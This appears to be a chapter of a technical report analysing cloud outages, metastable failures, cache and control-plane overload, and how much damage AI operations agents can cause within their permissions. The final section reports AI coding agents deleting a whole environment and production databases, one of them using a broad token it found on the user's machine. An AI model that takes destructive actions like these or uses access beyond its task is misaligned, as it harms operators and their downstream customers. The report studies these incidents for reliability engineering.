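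Cloudflare's engineers lost their normal access in a similar way in June 2022. Strickx and Hartman's *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* attributes the outage to a change in the order of some routing rules. The change put a rule that rejected all remaining routes ahead of the rules that announced the routes engineers used to reach 19 data centres. Those sites were 4% of the network, but the outage affected half of all requests. Cloudflare had staged the rollout, but the early stages included only sites with an older design, and the change didn't harm those sites. Engineers regained control through backup procedures, then delayed the recovery by accidentally undoing one another's repairs.

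Cloudflare planned to add an automatic "commit-confirm" rollback, in which a router applies a change and then reverses it unless the operator confirms it within a set time. The router therefore also undoes a change that cuts the operator off. This seems particularly useful for operations agents, whose language model may run in another company's data centre. A bad route change could separate the agent from its model and leave it unable to make any repair. The method is less useful when the damage lies outside the router. In February 2026, restoring the routes alone would not have brought back the product assignments that the clean-up task had deleted.

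## Shared caches: the Slack outage of February 2022

On 22 February 2022, a routine software upgrade set off an outage at the workplace messaging service Slack by emptying part of a shared cache. Engineers paused the upgrade early in the outage, but this made no difference because the database behind the cache was already too overloaded to refill it.

### How a cache protects a database

A cache keeps copies of frequently used data in fast memory. In the common "look-aside" arrangement, a program checks the cache first. If the data isn't there (a miss), the program reads it from the database and puts a copy in the cache. The hit rate is the share of requests for which the data is already in the cache.

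If *R* requests arrive each second and the hit rate is *h*, the database receives

*R*(1 − *h*)

requests a second. At 100,000 requests a second and a hit rate of 95%, that is 5,000. If the hit rate falls to 85%, it is 15,000. The cache is still doing nearly nine-tenths of its former work, but the database's load has tripled.

Companies count on the cache when they decide how much database capacity to buy. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

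### From an upgrade to an empty cache

*Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) is the fullest account of the outage. Laura Nolan led the response and was one of the users who couldn't connect.

Slack's servers each ran an agent for Consul, a program that keeps a directory of which servers are available. Another program, Mcrib, watched the directory and decided which cache servers to use. Engineers were upgrading the Consul agents on 25% of the servers at a time. Within each step the agents restarted slowly, one after another, to avoid disturbing any service. Two steps in the previous week had caused no trouble. The third was under way on 22 February when traffic reached its peak for the day, and the failure then developed as follows:

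1. The agent on a cache server shut down and took the server out of the directory, as agents do whenever they stop.
2. Mcrib replaced the server with a spare, which was empty.
3. The agent started again and put the original server back in the directory. Mcrib erased that server's contents before using it again, in case they had gone out of date.
4. As this happened on one cache server after another, the hit rate fell and more requests reached the database.
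5. The database became so slow that most of the affected queries timed out. A query that times out returns nothing to store, so the cache couldn't refill.

Only the agent restarted in step 1. The cache program on the same server presumably kept running with its data intact, and Slack lost that data because of how Mcrib responded. Mcrib had replaced an older system that was slower to detect missing cache servers. Nolan considers Mcrib objectively better, but its speed made it discard cached data faster.

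One inefficient query made the cache misses put an unusually heavy load on the database. When someone opened Slack afresh, the app fetched the members of each of that person's group conversations. Slack had divided the relevant database table by user, so finding the members of one conversation meant querying every part of the table. The cache normally avoided this work, but if even one conversation was missing from it, Slack had to query every part.

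Suppose a user has 20 group conversations and each is in the cache with probability *h*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − *h*²⁰. That is 2% when *h* is 99.9% and 88% when *h* is 90%, so at 90% nearly everyone who opens Slack triggers the expensive query. Nolan writes that the load grew more than proportionally to the misses. The formula levels off as misses increase, so it doesn't explain that growth. Something else must have added to the load, probably retries, although Slack's apps spaced them out.

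### Getting the cache to refill

Users began reporting problems just after 6:00 AM Pacific time. Slack had more than 156,000 paying corporate customers, according to Fortune (2022).

Engineers saw early on that the database was overloaded, but they didn't know why. They limited how many people could start a new Slack session. Service became more normal for people who were already connected, but most others couldn't get in. With less load on the database, more queries could finish and put their results in the cache. The engineers then raised the limit too far and overloaded the database again, so they restored the tighter limit and raised it in smaller steps.

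They also rewrote the query to fetch only the missing conversations and let it read from replicas, extra copies of the database. A replica can be slightly out of date, but the membership of a group conversation never changed in Slack, so this did not matter. Slack (2022) reports that everyone should have been able to connect by 9:14 AM. The company declared the incident resolved at 11:24 AM.

After the outage, Slack changed how it upgrades Consul and moved the query to a table divided by conversation. It also began changing Mcrib, because a brief network fault could have removed many cache servers from the directory at once and done more damage than the slow restarts.

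The system could tolerate the latent defect in the query while the cache was full, and the restarts while the database had spare capacity.

### Facebook, September 2010

Facebook had a similar outage on 23 September 2010, in which its own software kept emptying the cache. It lasted about two and a half hours, and Facebook (2010) called it the worst in more than four years.

Facebook's software read configuration values from a cache, and databases held the permanent copies. When a program that used these values (a client) found an invalid one in the cache, it fetched a new copy from the databases. This worked well when only the cached copy was bad. That day, someone at Facebook changed the permanent copy to a value that the clients rejected as invalid. Every client tried to fetch a new copy at once, and hundreds of thousands of queries a second overwhelmed the databases.

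The clients also treated any database error as an invalid value and deleted the entry from the cache. Each failed query therefore removed a cached copy and led to more queries. The loop continued even after engineers corrected the original value. To stop it, they had to cut off all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the site, and then let users back in gradually. Facebook also switched off the automatic repairs.

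Each client's deletion was a small, sensible repair to one cached value. Limiting what a single client could delete would have helped little, because the damage came from the clients' combined deletions.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. At Slack, the trigger was the loss of cached data and the loop was the failure to refill the cache. EC2's lease system behaved the same way in October 2025, when it stayed overloaded after DynamoDB had recovered.

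A system is "vulnerable" in this scheme if it works normally but a large enough trigger could make it fail. AWS engineer Brooker (2021) recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and found 21. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade were metastable. Engineers' mistakes and latent bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by reducing load directly. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted more than three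 days.

The sample consists mostly of failures bad enough to need a public explanation, so it can't show how often such failures happen. Some reports were also vague, and Huang and colleagues had to judge whether a feedback loop was present. Their experiments are stronger evidence because they could control the trigger.

In one experiment, researchers ran a database on three servers and briefly cut the processor time available to the main server. Clients retried each failed request up to four times.

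| Cut in processor time | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | stayed down |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that stayed down, the servers regained their full processor time after ten seconds, but useful work remained about 90% below normal. The paper shows only one run for each setting, so the exact boundary may be partly due to chance. Still, an operator watching the first run would have had little reason to expect the second.

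In another experiment, the researchers put a cache in front of a database and deleted the most popular items from the cache as the trigger. At low request rates, the system recovered even after they wiped the whole cache. At higher rates, smaller deletions kept it down for the full hour they waited. Raising the request timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable, because more of the slow queries finished in time to refill the cache.

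Huang and colleagues also derive a load below which a system always recovers once the trigger ends. This load is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can worsen the overload. If clients retry at most twice, each request can arrive up to three times, so a system that can handle 9,000 requests a second will always recover if its load is below 3,000. With unlimited retries, no load guarantees recovery. Companies knowingly run vulnerable systems because keeping two-thirds of the capacity idle is expensive.

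### Predicting the tipping point

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and service emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable to these failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, develops the mathematics further. Its main example is a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients give up after nine seconds and retry up to three times. Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one has to wait nine seconds, so clients start retrying requests that are still in the queue. In a simulation, the arrival rate rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full ten minutes after the rate had returned to normal. Cutting arrivals to eight a second cleared the queue quickly.

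The method takes milliseconds to identify dangerous settings and up to a few hours to estimate recovery times, whereas one load test can take a day or more. But the method covers only retry storms and wouldn't model a cache that can't refill.

Two papers led by Ali Farahbakhsh take a more general approach. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, within its model, a system can have such states only if it contains a feedback cycle. A cycle isn't sufficient, since an ordinary queue has one and always drains. In the paper's example, a server completes three requests per round and clients start retrying when more than four are waiting. The queue empties after a burst of eight requests but never empties after a burst of ten, even if no new requests arrive, because three retries replace the three requests completed in each round.

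The second paper, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), traces these failures to components that each act to stabilize the system but disrupt one another. One case comes from a large gaming platform, where a program put servers to sleep if they stopped sending regular signals and woke idle ones to replace them. After some servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their signals. Sleep commands took effect faster than wake commands, so the program kept removing working servers before their replacements were ready. The proposed remedy is to delay each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start, and to cancel it if the system has recovered by then. An AI agent that replaces unhealthy servers could follow the same rule without knowing why they were unhealthy.

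For decades, engineers have had standard methods for preventing deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever. Farahbakhsh and colleagues write that no equivalent methods exist yet for metastable failures.

### Permission to restart a cache

Restarting or emptying a cache does not change stored data, because the database still holds the originals. A permission system treats either action as an operation on one named resource, and a security reviewer would probably consider it one of the safer permissions to give an operations agent. At Slack, W(a) was the agent software on some of the servers, while R(a) included the database and everyone trying to open the app.

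Deleting a DNS record breaks the programs that look it up, whatever the time of day, but emptying a cache server may do no harm if the load is low at that moment. Suppose the cache in the first example is split equally across 20 servers, and the database can handle 12,000 requests a second. The table shows the database's load just after some of the cache servers lose their contents.

| Requests per second | Cache servers emptied | Load on the database | Can it cope? |
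|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 9,750 | yes |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14,500 | no |
| 40,000 | 5 | 11,500 | yes |
| 40,000 | 6 | 13,400 | no |

A fixed permission to restart cache servers doesn't change with the request rate, the hit rate, or whether another actor emptied a server a minute ago. Two agents that each restart one server during peak hours could together overload the database, even though either restart alone would have been safe.

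A tool could do this calculation before each restart and then wait for the hit rate to recover before allowing the next one. That would be much better than a fixed rule, but the tool would need to know how much load a miss puts on the database. The table is based on one simple query per miss, while at Slack one missing entry could trigger a query to every part of the database.

An agent's past successes are also weak evidence, as Slack's first two upgrade steps showed. In Twitter's early years, restarting even one cache server was dangerous. Luu and Yue quote Yao Yue as saying that in her first six months there, "every time I restarted a cache server, it was a SEV-0", an incident of the highest severity.

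Clearing a cache is also standard troubleshooting advice, so an agent is likely to try it. At 9:07 AM on the day of the outage, Slack advised users to reload the app and, if that failed, to reset its cache. An app that has lost its stored data presumably has to fetch it from Slack's servers again, and engineers had been limiting those fetches.

An agent also can't undo the restart if errors appear, because starting the server again doesn't bring back its contents. To relieve the overloaded database, Slack's engineers had to turn users away and rewrite a query. Few companies would let an agent do either without asking, so an agent with permission only to restart cache servers could cause an outage that it isn't allowed to fix.

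## Control-plane load and lost capacity: OpenAI in 2024 and Microsoft 365 in 2026

All of OpenAI's services failed on 11 December 2024 because a new monitoring service had taken up capacity that they needed. Nobody had emptied, deleted or miswritten anything those services used, whereas Slack's upgrade had emptied cache servers that other programs relied on. In November 2026, most users of Microsoft's email service lost access to their mailboxes, in some cases for most of a day, after routine events reduced the capacity of some shared servers and increased the load on them.

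### A monitoring service on every node

Kubernetes is software that runs programs on a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts or moves those programs when something fails. Each machine is called a node. Nodes, engineers and other software read and change the cluster's state by sending requests to its API servers, which are part of its control plane.

According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company ran hundreds of these clusters. To improve reliability, engineers deployed a new service that collected more detailed measurements of the control planes. Its configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request used more resources in a larger cluster. With thousands of nodes sending requests at once, the control plane failed in most of the large clusters.

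The outage began at 3:16 PM Pacific time. ChatGPT and the video generator Sora had fully recovered by 7:01 PM. The outage ended at 7:38 PM, when the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, recovered.

Engineers had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and found no problems. Let *n* be the number of nodes. If the cost of one request is proportional to *n*, and every node sends requests at the same rate, the total load is proportional to

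*n* × *n* = *n*².

OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its clusters, but suppose the test cluster has 100 nodes and a production cluster has 2,000. The production cluster has 20 times as many nodes but 400 times the load. Even if its API servers have 20 times the capacity, a service that used 5% of the test cluster's control-plane capacity would use all of the production cluster's. Engineers could still have found the problem on a small cluster by running the service at two sizes, because doubling the number of nodes would have quadrupled the load.

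The engineers mainly worried that the new service would take processor time and memory from other programs on the same nodes. They checked both in every cluster beforehand, but they didn't check the load on the API servers.

### How stored DNS answers hid the failure

OpenAI's models run on the data plane, which should keep working without the control plane, much as AWS servers that are already running do. But the programs on the data plane used DNS to find one another, and DNS in these clusters depended on the API servers. Each node stored recent DNS answers, so programs could still reach one another until those answers expired over the next 20 minutes.

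| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 PM | The rollout to all clusters begins |
| 3:13 PM | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 PM | The first customers notice problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 PM | The rollout finishes |
| 3:40 PM | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 PM | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 PM | The last cluster recovers |

The alerts came 22 minutes into a 29-minute rollout. If the rollout moved at an even pace, about three-quarters of the clusters already had the change by then. (OpenAI also gives 3:12 PM as the time of deployment, perhaps because the change reached the large clusters then.) The rollout's checks monitored the services, which were still working because of the stored answers, and did too little to monitor the clusters themselves. A longer pause between groups of clusters would have helped only if it had lasted longer than the stored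 answers.

Once the answers expired, programs sent far more lookups to the DNS servers, and this put still more load on the control plane.

Mauskop (2024) writes in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* that engineers at Render, a company that runs its own Kubernetes clusters, had run into the same DNS dependency problem. He argues that if OpenAI's setup resembled Render's, a couple of lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe.

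### Locked out by the load

Cloudflare's engineers needed about two hours to diagnose the company's November 2025 outage. OpenAI's engineers knew the cause within minutes, but the first cluster took another 80 minutes to recover. They had to send a request to the API servers to remove the monitoring service, and the servers were too overloaded to accept it.

They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the administrative APIs to stop new heavy requests, and gave the API servers more resources. Shrinking the clusters should work quickly if load grows with the square of the number of nodes, because removing half the nodes would remove three-quarters of the load. Eventually they regained enough control to delete the service. Some clusters stayed impaired after that because many programs were downloading the files they needed at the same time and hit download limits.

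OpenAI promised to release every infrastructure configuration change in phases, with checks on the clusters as well as the services. It also promised emergency access to the API servers and a data plane that could run longer without them. It planned drills in which engineers replace a whole cluster quickly.

An operations agent would have been locked out too, because it would have needed the same API servers for repairs. If it ran on OpenAI's models, it would probably have stopped working altogether.

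### Effects through data and effects through load

In the DynamoDB outage, and in Google's and Cloudflare's in 2025, the harm spread through data, as programs read and acted on a record, policy or file with wrong or missing contents. At OpenAI it spread through load. An action used capacity that other programs needed, so they would have failed even if all the data had been correct.

Software can often catch a harmful change to data by inspecting it, for example by rejecting blank fields or a file with too many entries. Inspecting individual requests would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because any one of the monitoring requests would have been harmless alone. The damage depended on how many arrived together and how much spare capacity the API servers had. Engineers can correct bad data by restoring an earlier version, but to fix an overloaded system they have to reduce the load or add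 capacity.

An actor with read-only access can't change data but can still add load, because answering a read uses a server's processor time, memory and network capacity. OpenAI doesn't list the operations its monitoring service performed, but collecting measurements normally requires only reading. An engineer's blog, ahmet.im (2024), likewise describes the incident as a monitoring program overloading the API server by collecting telemetry from it.

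The notation used so far misses this. A read writes nothing, so W(a) is the empty set. The empty set lies inside every scope, so the test W(a) ⊆ S passes for any read by any actor. R(a) is built up from W(a), so it comes out empty too, and the calculation gives a read no reach at all. To include load, the calculation has to start from

W(a) ∪ U(a),

where U(a) is the set of resources whose capacity the action uses or removes. For the monitoring service, U(a) contains the API servers. The next round adds DNS, and the one after that adds every service that looks up names.

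But nearly every request uses some capacity somewhere, so the result will often be a long list of resources that are in no danger. Whoever judges the action also needs to know how much capacity it uses and how much is left.

Companies often regard read-only access as the safe way to introduce an operations agent. The OpenAI outage is weaker evidence against this than it may seem, because causing it required permission to deploy software that made every node send requests, which read-only access does not include. One agent reading from one place would rarely overload a healthy control plane. If each of the 2,000 nodes in the example sends one request a minute, an agent that sends the same request every five seconds adds 12 a minute, or less than 1%.

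The risk is greater during an incident. A company might start dozens of agents when alerts fire, and each might begin by listing everything in the cluster, just when the API servers have the least spare capacity. Limiting the number of requests would help only partly, because some requests use far more server capacity than others, as in Microsoft's database incident of December 2025.

An agent could also cause an outage like OpenAI's if someone asked it to improve monitoring and let it deploy software. The new monitoring service's account might have only read permissions, so a security reviewer who checked that account would find little to object to.

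### Microsoft 365, November 2026

The second outage involved only ordinary email traffic. It began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 and hit Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, hardest. Microsoft (2026) lists 13 other affected services, including Teams, SharePoint Online, OneDrive, Copilot and the security product Defender. According to the Associated Press, Downdetector received reports from 74 countries and territories within about an hour (cited in Mercer, 2026, *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive*).

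Connections to Exchange Online pass through a large group of servers called the networking gateway. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix with a latent defect on these servers. Under certain loads, processes on a server competed for the same lock until the server stopped responding. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the fix was rolled out in stages over several weeks and then ran worldwide without trouble, for more than three months in all. Microsoft had load-tested it only on older, weaker hardware, and the defect was worse on newer servers with more processor cores. Like OpenAI's test cluster, Microsoft's test machines were too small to show the problem.

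Microsoft attributes the failure in November to three conditions that coincided:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity. The preliminary report put the reduction at nearly 14% but blamed an "unrelated issue" from the previous day. The final report, dated 20 November, is probably right, since Microsoft had more time to investigate.
- At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, software moved Teams traffic to this gateway from a second, separate one. Microsoft regards such moves as routine.
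- About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Servers began to lock up, and automatic traffic management sent their users to the servers that still worked, which then locked up under the extra load. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Microsoft divides the gateway into regional units to keep failures from spreading, but a separate fault made the divisions ineffective. The preliminary report didn't explain that fault.

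Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could switch to the other gateway, but Exchange Online couldn't, "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft's preliminary report, reprinted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Teams could therefore move its traffic onto the gateway that Exchange used, but Exchange had no alternative when that gateway failed.

Microsoft hasn't published the gateway's load, so the figures below are invented. They assume 100 servers, 14 of them out for maintenance in some rows. A server without the defect can handle 1.00 unit of work, and one with the defect locks up above 0.80 units.

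| Conditions | Total load | Working servers | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak traffic only | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Peak traffic and maintenance | 60 | 86 | 0.70 |
| Peak traffic and Teams | 70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Maintenance and Teams, at a quiet hour | 50 | 86 | 0.58 |
| All three | 70 | 86 | 0.81 |

Only the last row exceeds 0.80, and a server without the defect could have handled even that load. After the first lock-up, 85 servers share the same 70 units, so each carries 0.82. Once fewer than 70 servers remain, each carries more than 1.00, which is too much even for a server without the defect. From then on, the redistributed load alone would be enough to continue the collapse that the defect started.

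This helps explain why restarting servers didn't work. By about 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, engineers had found that total traffic was normal and that the working servers were overloaded because so many others were missing. They restarted many servers, but each stopped again when traffic reached it, the same kind of metastable failure seen at Slack. By 22:00 UTC nothing they had tried had worked. Microsoft's tools for reversing changes didn't help quickly either, because the faulty change was months old.

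At 07:20 UTC on 13 November, engineers began restoring the earlier code and returning servers in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe. Webmail was back to normal worldwide at 14:17 UTC, and Microsoft said the outage ended at 16:10, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Some customers recovered sooner. Tony Redmond, who writes for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, began receiving email again after nearly 18 hours.

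365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report, notes that Microsoft's next steps run into 2027 and that some have no date yet.

### Fibre maintenance in Oregon

Three months earlier, on 20 August 2026, planned maintenance on fibre-optic cables disrupted a whole Google Cloud region, us-west1 in Oregon. The work reduced network capacity between the region's data centres by more than Google expected. Google Cloud (2026) reports that automatic rerouting failed to move the traffic onto other links, so the remaining ones became congested. The disruption lasted from 8:00 AM to 10:22 AM Pacific time and affected more than 25 products.

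Spanner, Google's distributed database, was among the first systems to slow down. Its copies must exchange messages to agree on each change, and the congested network delayed or lost those messages. Services that depended on such systems, including Cloud Storage and the service that checks permissions, then began to time out, and retries added more traffic.

Microsoft's redistribution worked as designed and spread the failure. At Google, traffic stayed on congested links because rerouting failed. Either mechanism can help only if the destination has enough spare capacity. Google's engineers moved work out of the region, restored the fibre capacity and let traffic return in stages. Other regions were unaffected.

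At 10:13 AM, Google used its status page to advise customers to switch to other regions where they could. People would follow such advice at different speeds, which spreads the load over time. If thousands of companies had agents that watched the status page and switched within seconds, the receiving region could get a surge of new work, even though each agent would have changed only its own company's resources. There is no sign that this happened in August.

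### What could anyone have been refused?

Someone at OpenAI could reasonably have held the deployment until engineers had measured its effect on the API servers. Google's maintenance crew could have waited for proof that other links could carry the traffic. Google now plans stricter safety checks and redundancy requirements before such work begins. In both cases, one actor's action was enough to start the problem, though Google's crew had also relied on rerouting that failed.

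Microsoft's outage would have been harder to prevent by forbidding an action. Microsoft states that the three conditions together lay "within normal operating parameters" and would have caused no disruption without the defect. A rule against maintenance would leave servers unrepaired, and nobody can forbid customers from reading their email at the busiest hour. Refusing the Windows fix would have prevented the outage, but the fix had passed its tests and a staged rollout.

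The Teams move took place at 8:07 PM on the US East Coast, when traffic was presumably well below its peak, so a permission check at that moment would have shown plenty of spare capacity. The move was still in force at the next day's peak. A check that runs only once, when the actor makes the request, can't account for load that arrives 15 hours later.

Checking all the conditions together would be better than checking each one separately. For example, a minimum-capacity rule could forbid any action that leaves too few working servers for the expected peak. But the rule depends on an estimate of how much a server can handle, and before November Microsoft had no reason to think its servers could handle less than usual. In the invented example, the rule would allow all three conditions because 0.81 is below 1.00. It would have stopped one of them only if it had kept about a fifth of the capacity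 in reserve.

The traffic management software could have limited the outage by turning away excess work instead of sending it to servers that were close to failing. People connected to the failed servers would have seen errors, but many others could have kept working. The software would again have needed a limit below the unknown point at which the defect appeared. Alternatively, it could have reacted to the failures themselves. Once one server after another had stopped responding soon after receiving extra traffic, it could have stopped sending that traffic to the next one, whatever the cause.

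There was also an early warning when isolated servers failed in some regions in the hours after the Teams move, well before the peak. Engineers could perhaps have ended the maintenance early, or moved Teams back if its own gateway was healthy again.

Suppose a company gives these jobs to two operations agents, one for maintenance and one for Teams traffic. Each could stay within its permissions, check its own work and find nothing wrong, and the outage would still happen. To notice the danger, the Teams agent would have to keep watching the gateway after moving the traffic and know that maintenance had removed part of the capacity. That information belongs to another team, and the agent wouldn't see it if its read access covered only Teams.

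## What reported incidents with AI agents show

The two agents in the Microsoft example are hypothetical. In the best-known incidents of the past year, agents did simpler damage by deleting databases and whole environments that their permissions allowed them to delete.

One way to sort these incidents is by whether limiting the agent's permissions to what its task required would have prevented the damage. If so, the fault was overly broad permissions. Narrower permissions wouldn't have helped the forty-service company.

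### Kiro and Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in one region lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool for examining their cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let AWS's coding agent, Kiro, change the system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers also hadn't required the usual approval from a second person.

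Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder adds that the affected region was one of two in mainland China.

The Kiro deletion was a case of overly broad permissions. In both accounts, the permissions Kiro was using allowed the deletion, and a narrower role would probably have prevented it. There is no mention of damage to another service in either account, and Amazon says computing, storage and databases were not affected.

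The dispute is about whether AI had anything to do with the incident. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have run into the same problem. Either could have deleted the environment with the same permissions, but that doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete it, which few engineers would do first if asked to fix a problem in a live service.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption, which three employees linked to another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error had caused both incidents and that the earlier one hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements can both be true only if the earlier disruption affected an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS.

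### A command that named no resources

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer alexeyondata describes losing the online course platform they run. The engineer used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description and lists what it has created in a state file. To save about $5 to $10 a month, the engineer added a new website to the Terraform setup that ran the course platform, although Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised keeping the two separate.

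On 26 February 2026, the engineer asked Claude Code to deploy changes to the website:

1. The state file was still on the engineer's old computer. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began creating everything again. The engineer stopped it partway through.
2. Claude Code began finding and deleting the duplicates through AWS's command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile, the engineer copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one.
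4. When the agent couldn't finish the deletions that way, it switched to the command "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. The file now listed the course platform.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of coursework. AWS found a snapshot that the engineer couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

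The engineer thought the agent's explanation for the command sounded logical. But "terraform destroy" doesn't name any resources, so nobody could have told from the command alone what it would delete. Six days earlier, an empty filter had made Cloudflare's clean-up task select every customer's prefixes. In both cases, W(a) grew far beyond what the operator intended, but everything in it was inside the actor's scope. A separate AWS account for the new website, with its own credentials, would have protected the course platform.

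### A token left on disk

In a chapter on isolating agents, Jarmak recounts a spring 2026 report that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. According to Jarmak, the backups were unrecoverable because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backup store.

The details match an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder wrote that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent deleted the database and its attached backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud host.

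Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that deleting the storage volume was a reasonable step. It used an access token it had found on the user's machine. The token had the broadest of Railway's four kinds of access, which covered everything in the account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The deletion also cascaded to the backups, which then appeared to be unavailable.

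Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports, so Jarmak's account is wrong on that point if it describes the same incident. Jarmak's criticism of the credentials still holds, because one token could delete both the data and the customer's access to its backups.

This incident had both faults. The scope was too broad, because a token limited to the agent's task would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS's customers depended on the database, and their businesses were outside even that broad scope. Crane writes that some of these businesses can't operate without the software.

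The incident also makes resource scope harder to define. Someone reviewing the agent's permissions might have listed only the access it was given for its task. But the agent could search the machine for credentials, so its real scope included everything that any of those credentials could change.

### Amazon's shop

Amazon's online shop failed for several hours on 5 March 2026. Rooprai reported for Reuters that complaints on Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and that Amazon blamed a software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which draws on reports by the Financial Times and CNBC, describes the outage as one of four serious incidents in a week.

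An internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. Fortune (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon described the incidents as having a "high blast radius". CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

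Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't identify the incident or describe what the engineer changed. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice can make an "AI-assisted" change without using any "AI-written" code, so the original document's description and Amazon's could both fit this incident. The two accounts still differ on the number of incidents, since the document described a pattern and Amazon counts one.

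Amazon also wrote that its systems had allowed the engineer's error "to have broader impact than it should have". That seems more like the cloud outages than anything in the other three incidents does. But a person made the change and the AI tool only gave advice, so removing the tool's permission to make changes wouldn't have prevented the incident.

| Incident | Who made the change | Would a narrower scope have prevented it? | Reported harm outside the scope |
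|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | Kiro | probably | none |
| Course platform | Claude Code | yes | none |
| PocketOS | Cursor | yes | car rental companies |
| Amazon's shop | an engineer, on an AI tool's advice | unknown | unknown |

None of the four incidents is a clear case of an agent whose permissions suited its task causing an outage in resources they didn't cover. Such a case might be hard to recognise. The owner of a deleted database soon notices the loss and learns what caused it. But if an agent working under an employee's role changed a setting and another team's service failed, the logs might list only the employee's role. The company could then record the outage as human error, as Amazon did with the Kiro incident.

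### Security patches in November 2026

AI can also contribute to outages without changing any systems itself. In November 2026, several large organisations had disruptions within about a week, and officials linked some of them to a rush to fix security flaws that AI models had found. The causes given for each disruption vary considerably:

| Disruption | Cause given | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | security patches applied in real time | its chief executive |
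| JPMorgan Chase | an internal software bug | the bank |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment | the FAA |
| United Airlines | a technology problem | the airline |
| Exchange Online | a months-old bug, more traffic and less capacity | Microsoft |
| National Security Agency (NSA) internal network | badly applied patches | a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team |

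The firmest evidence for the patching explanation comes from Bank of America, whose chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly gave patching as the cause (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). According to a CNBC report cited by Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, the bank had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Warner's spokesperson told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages" and the NSA's.

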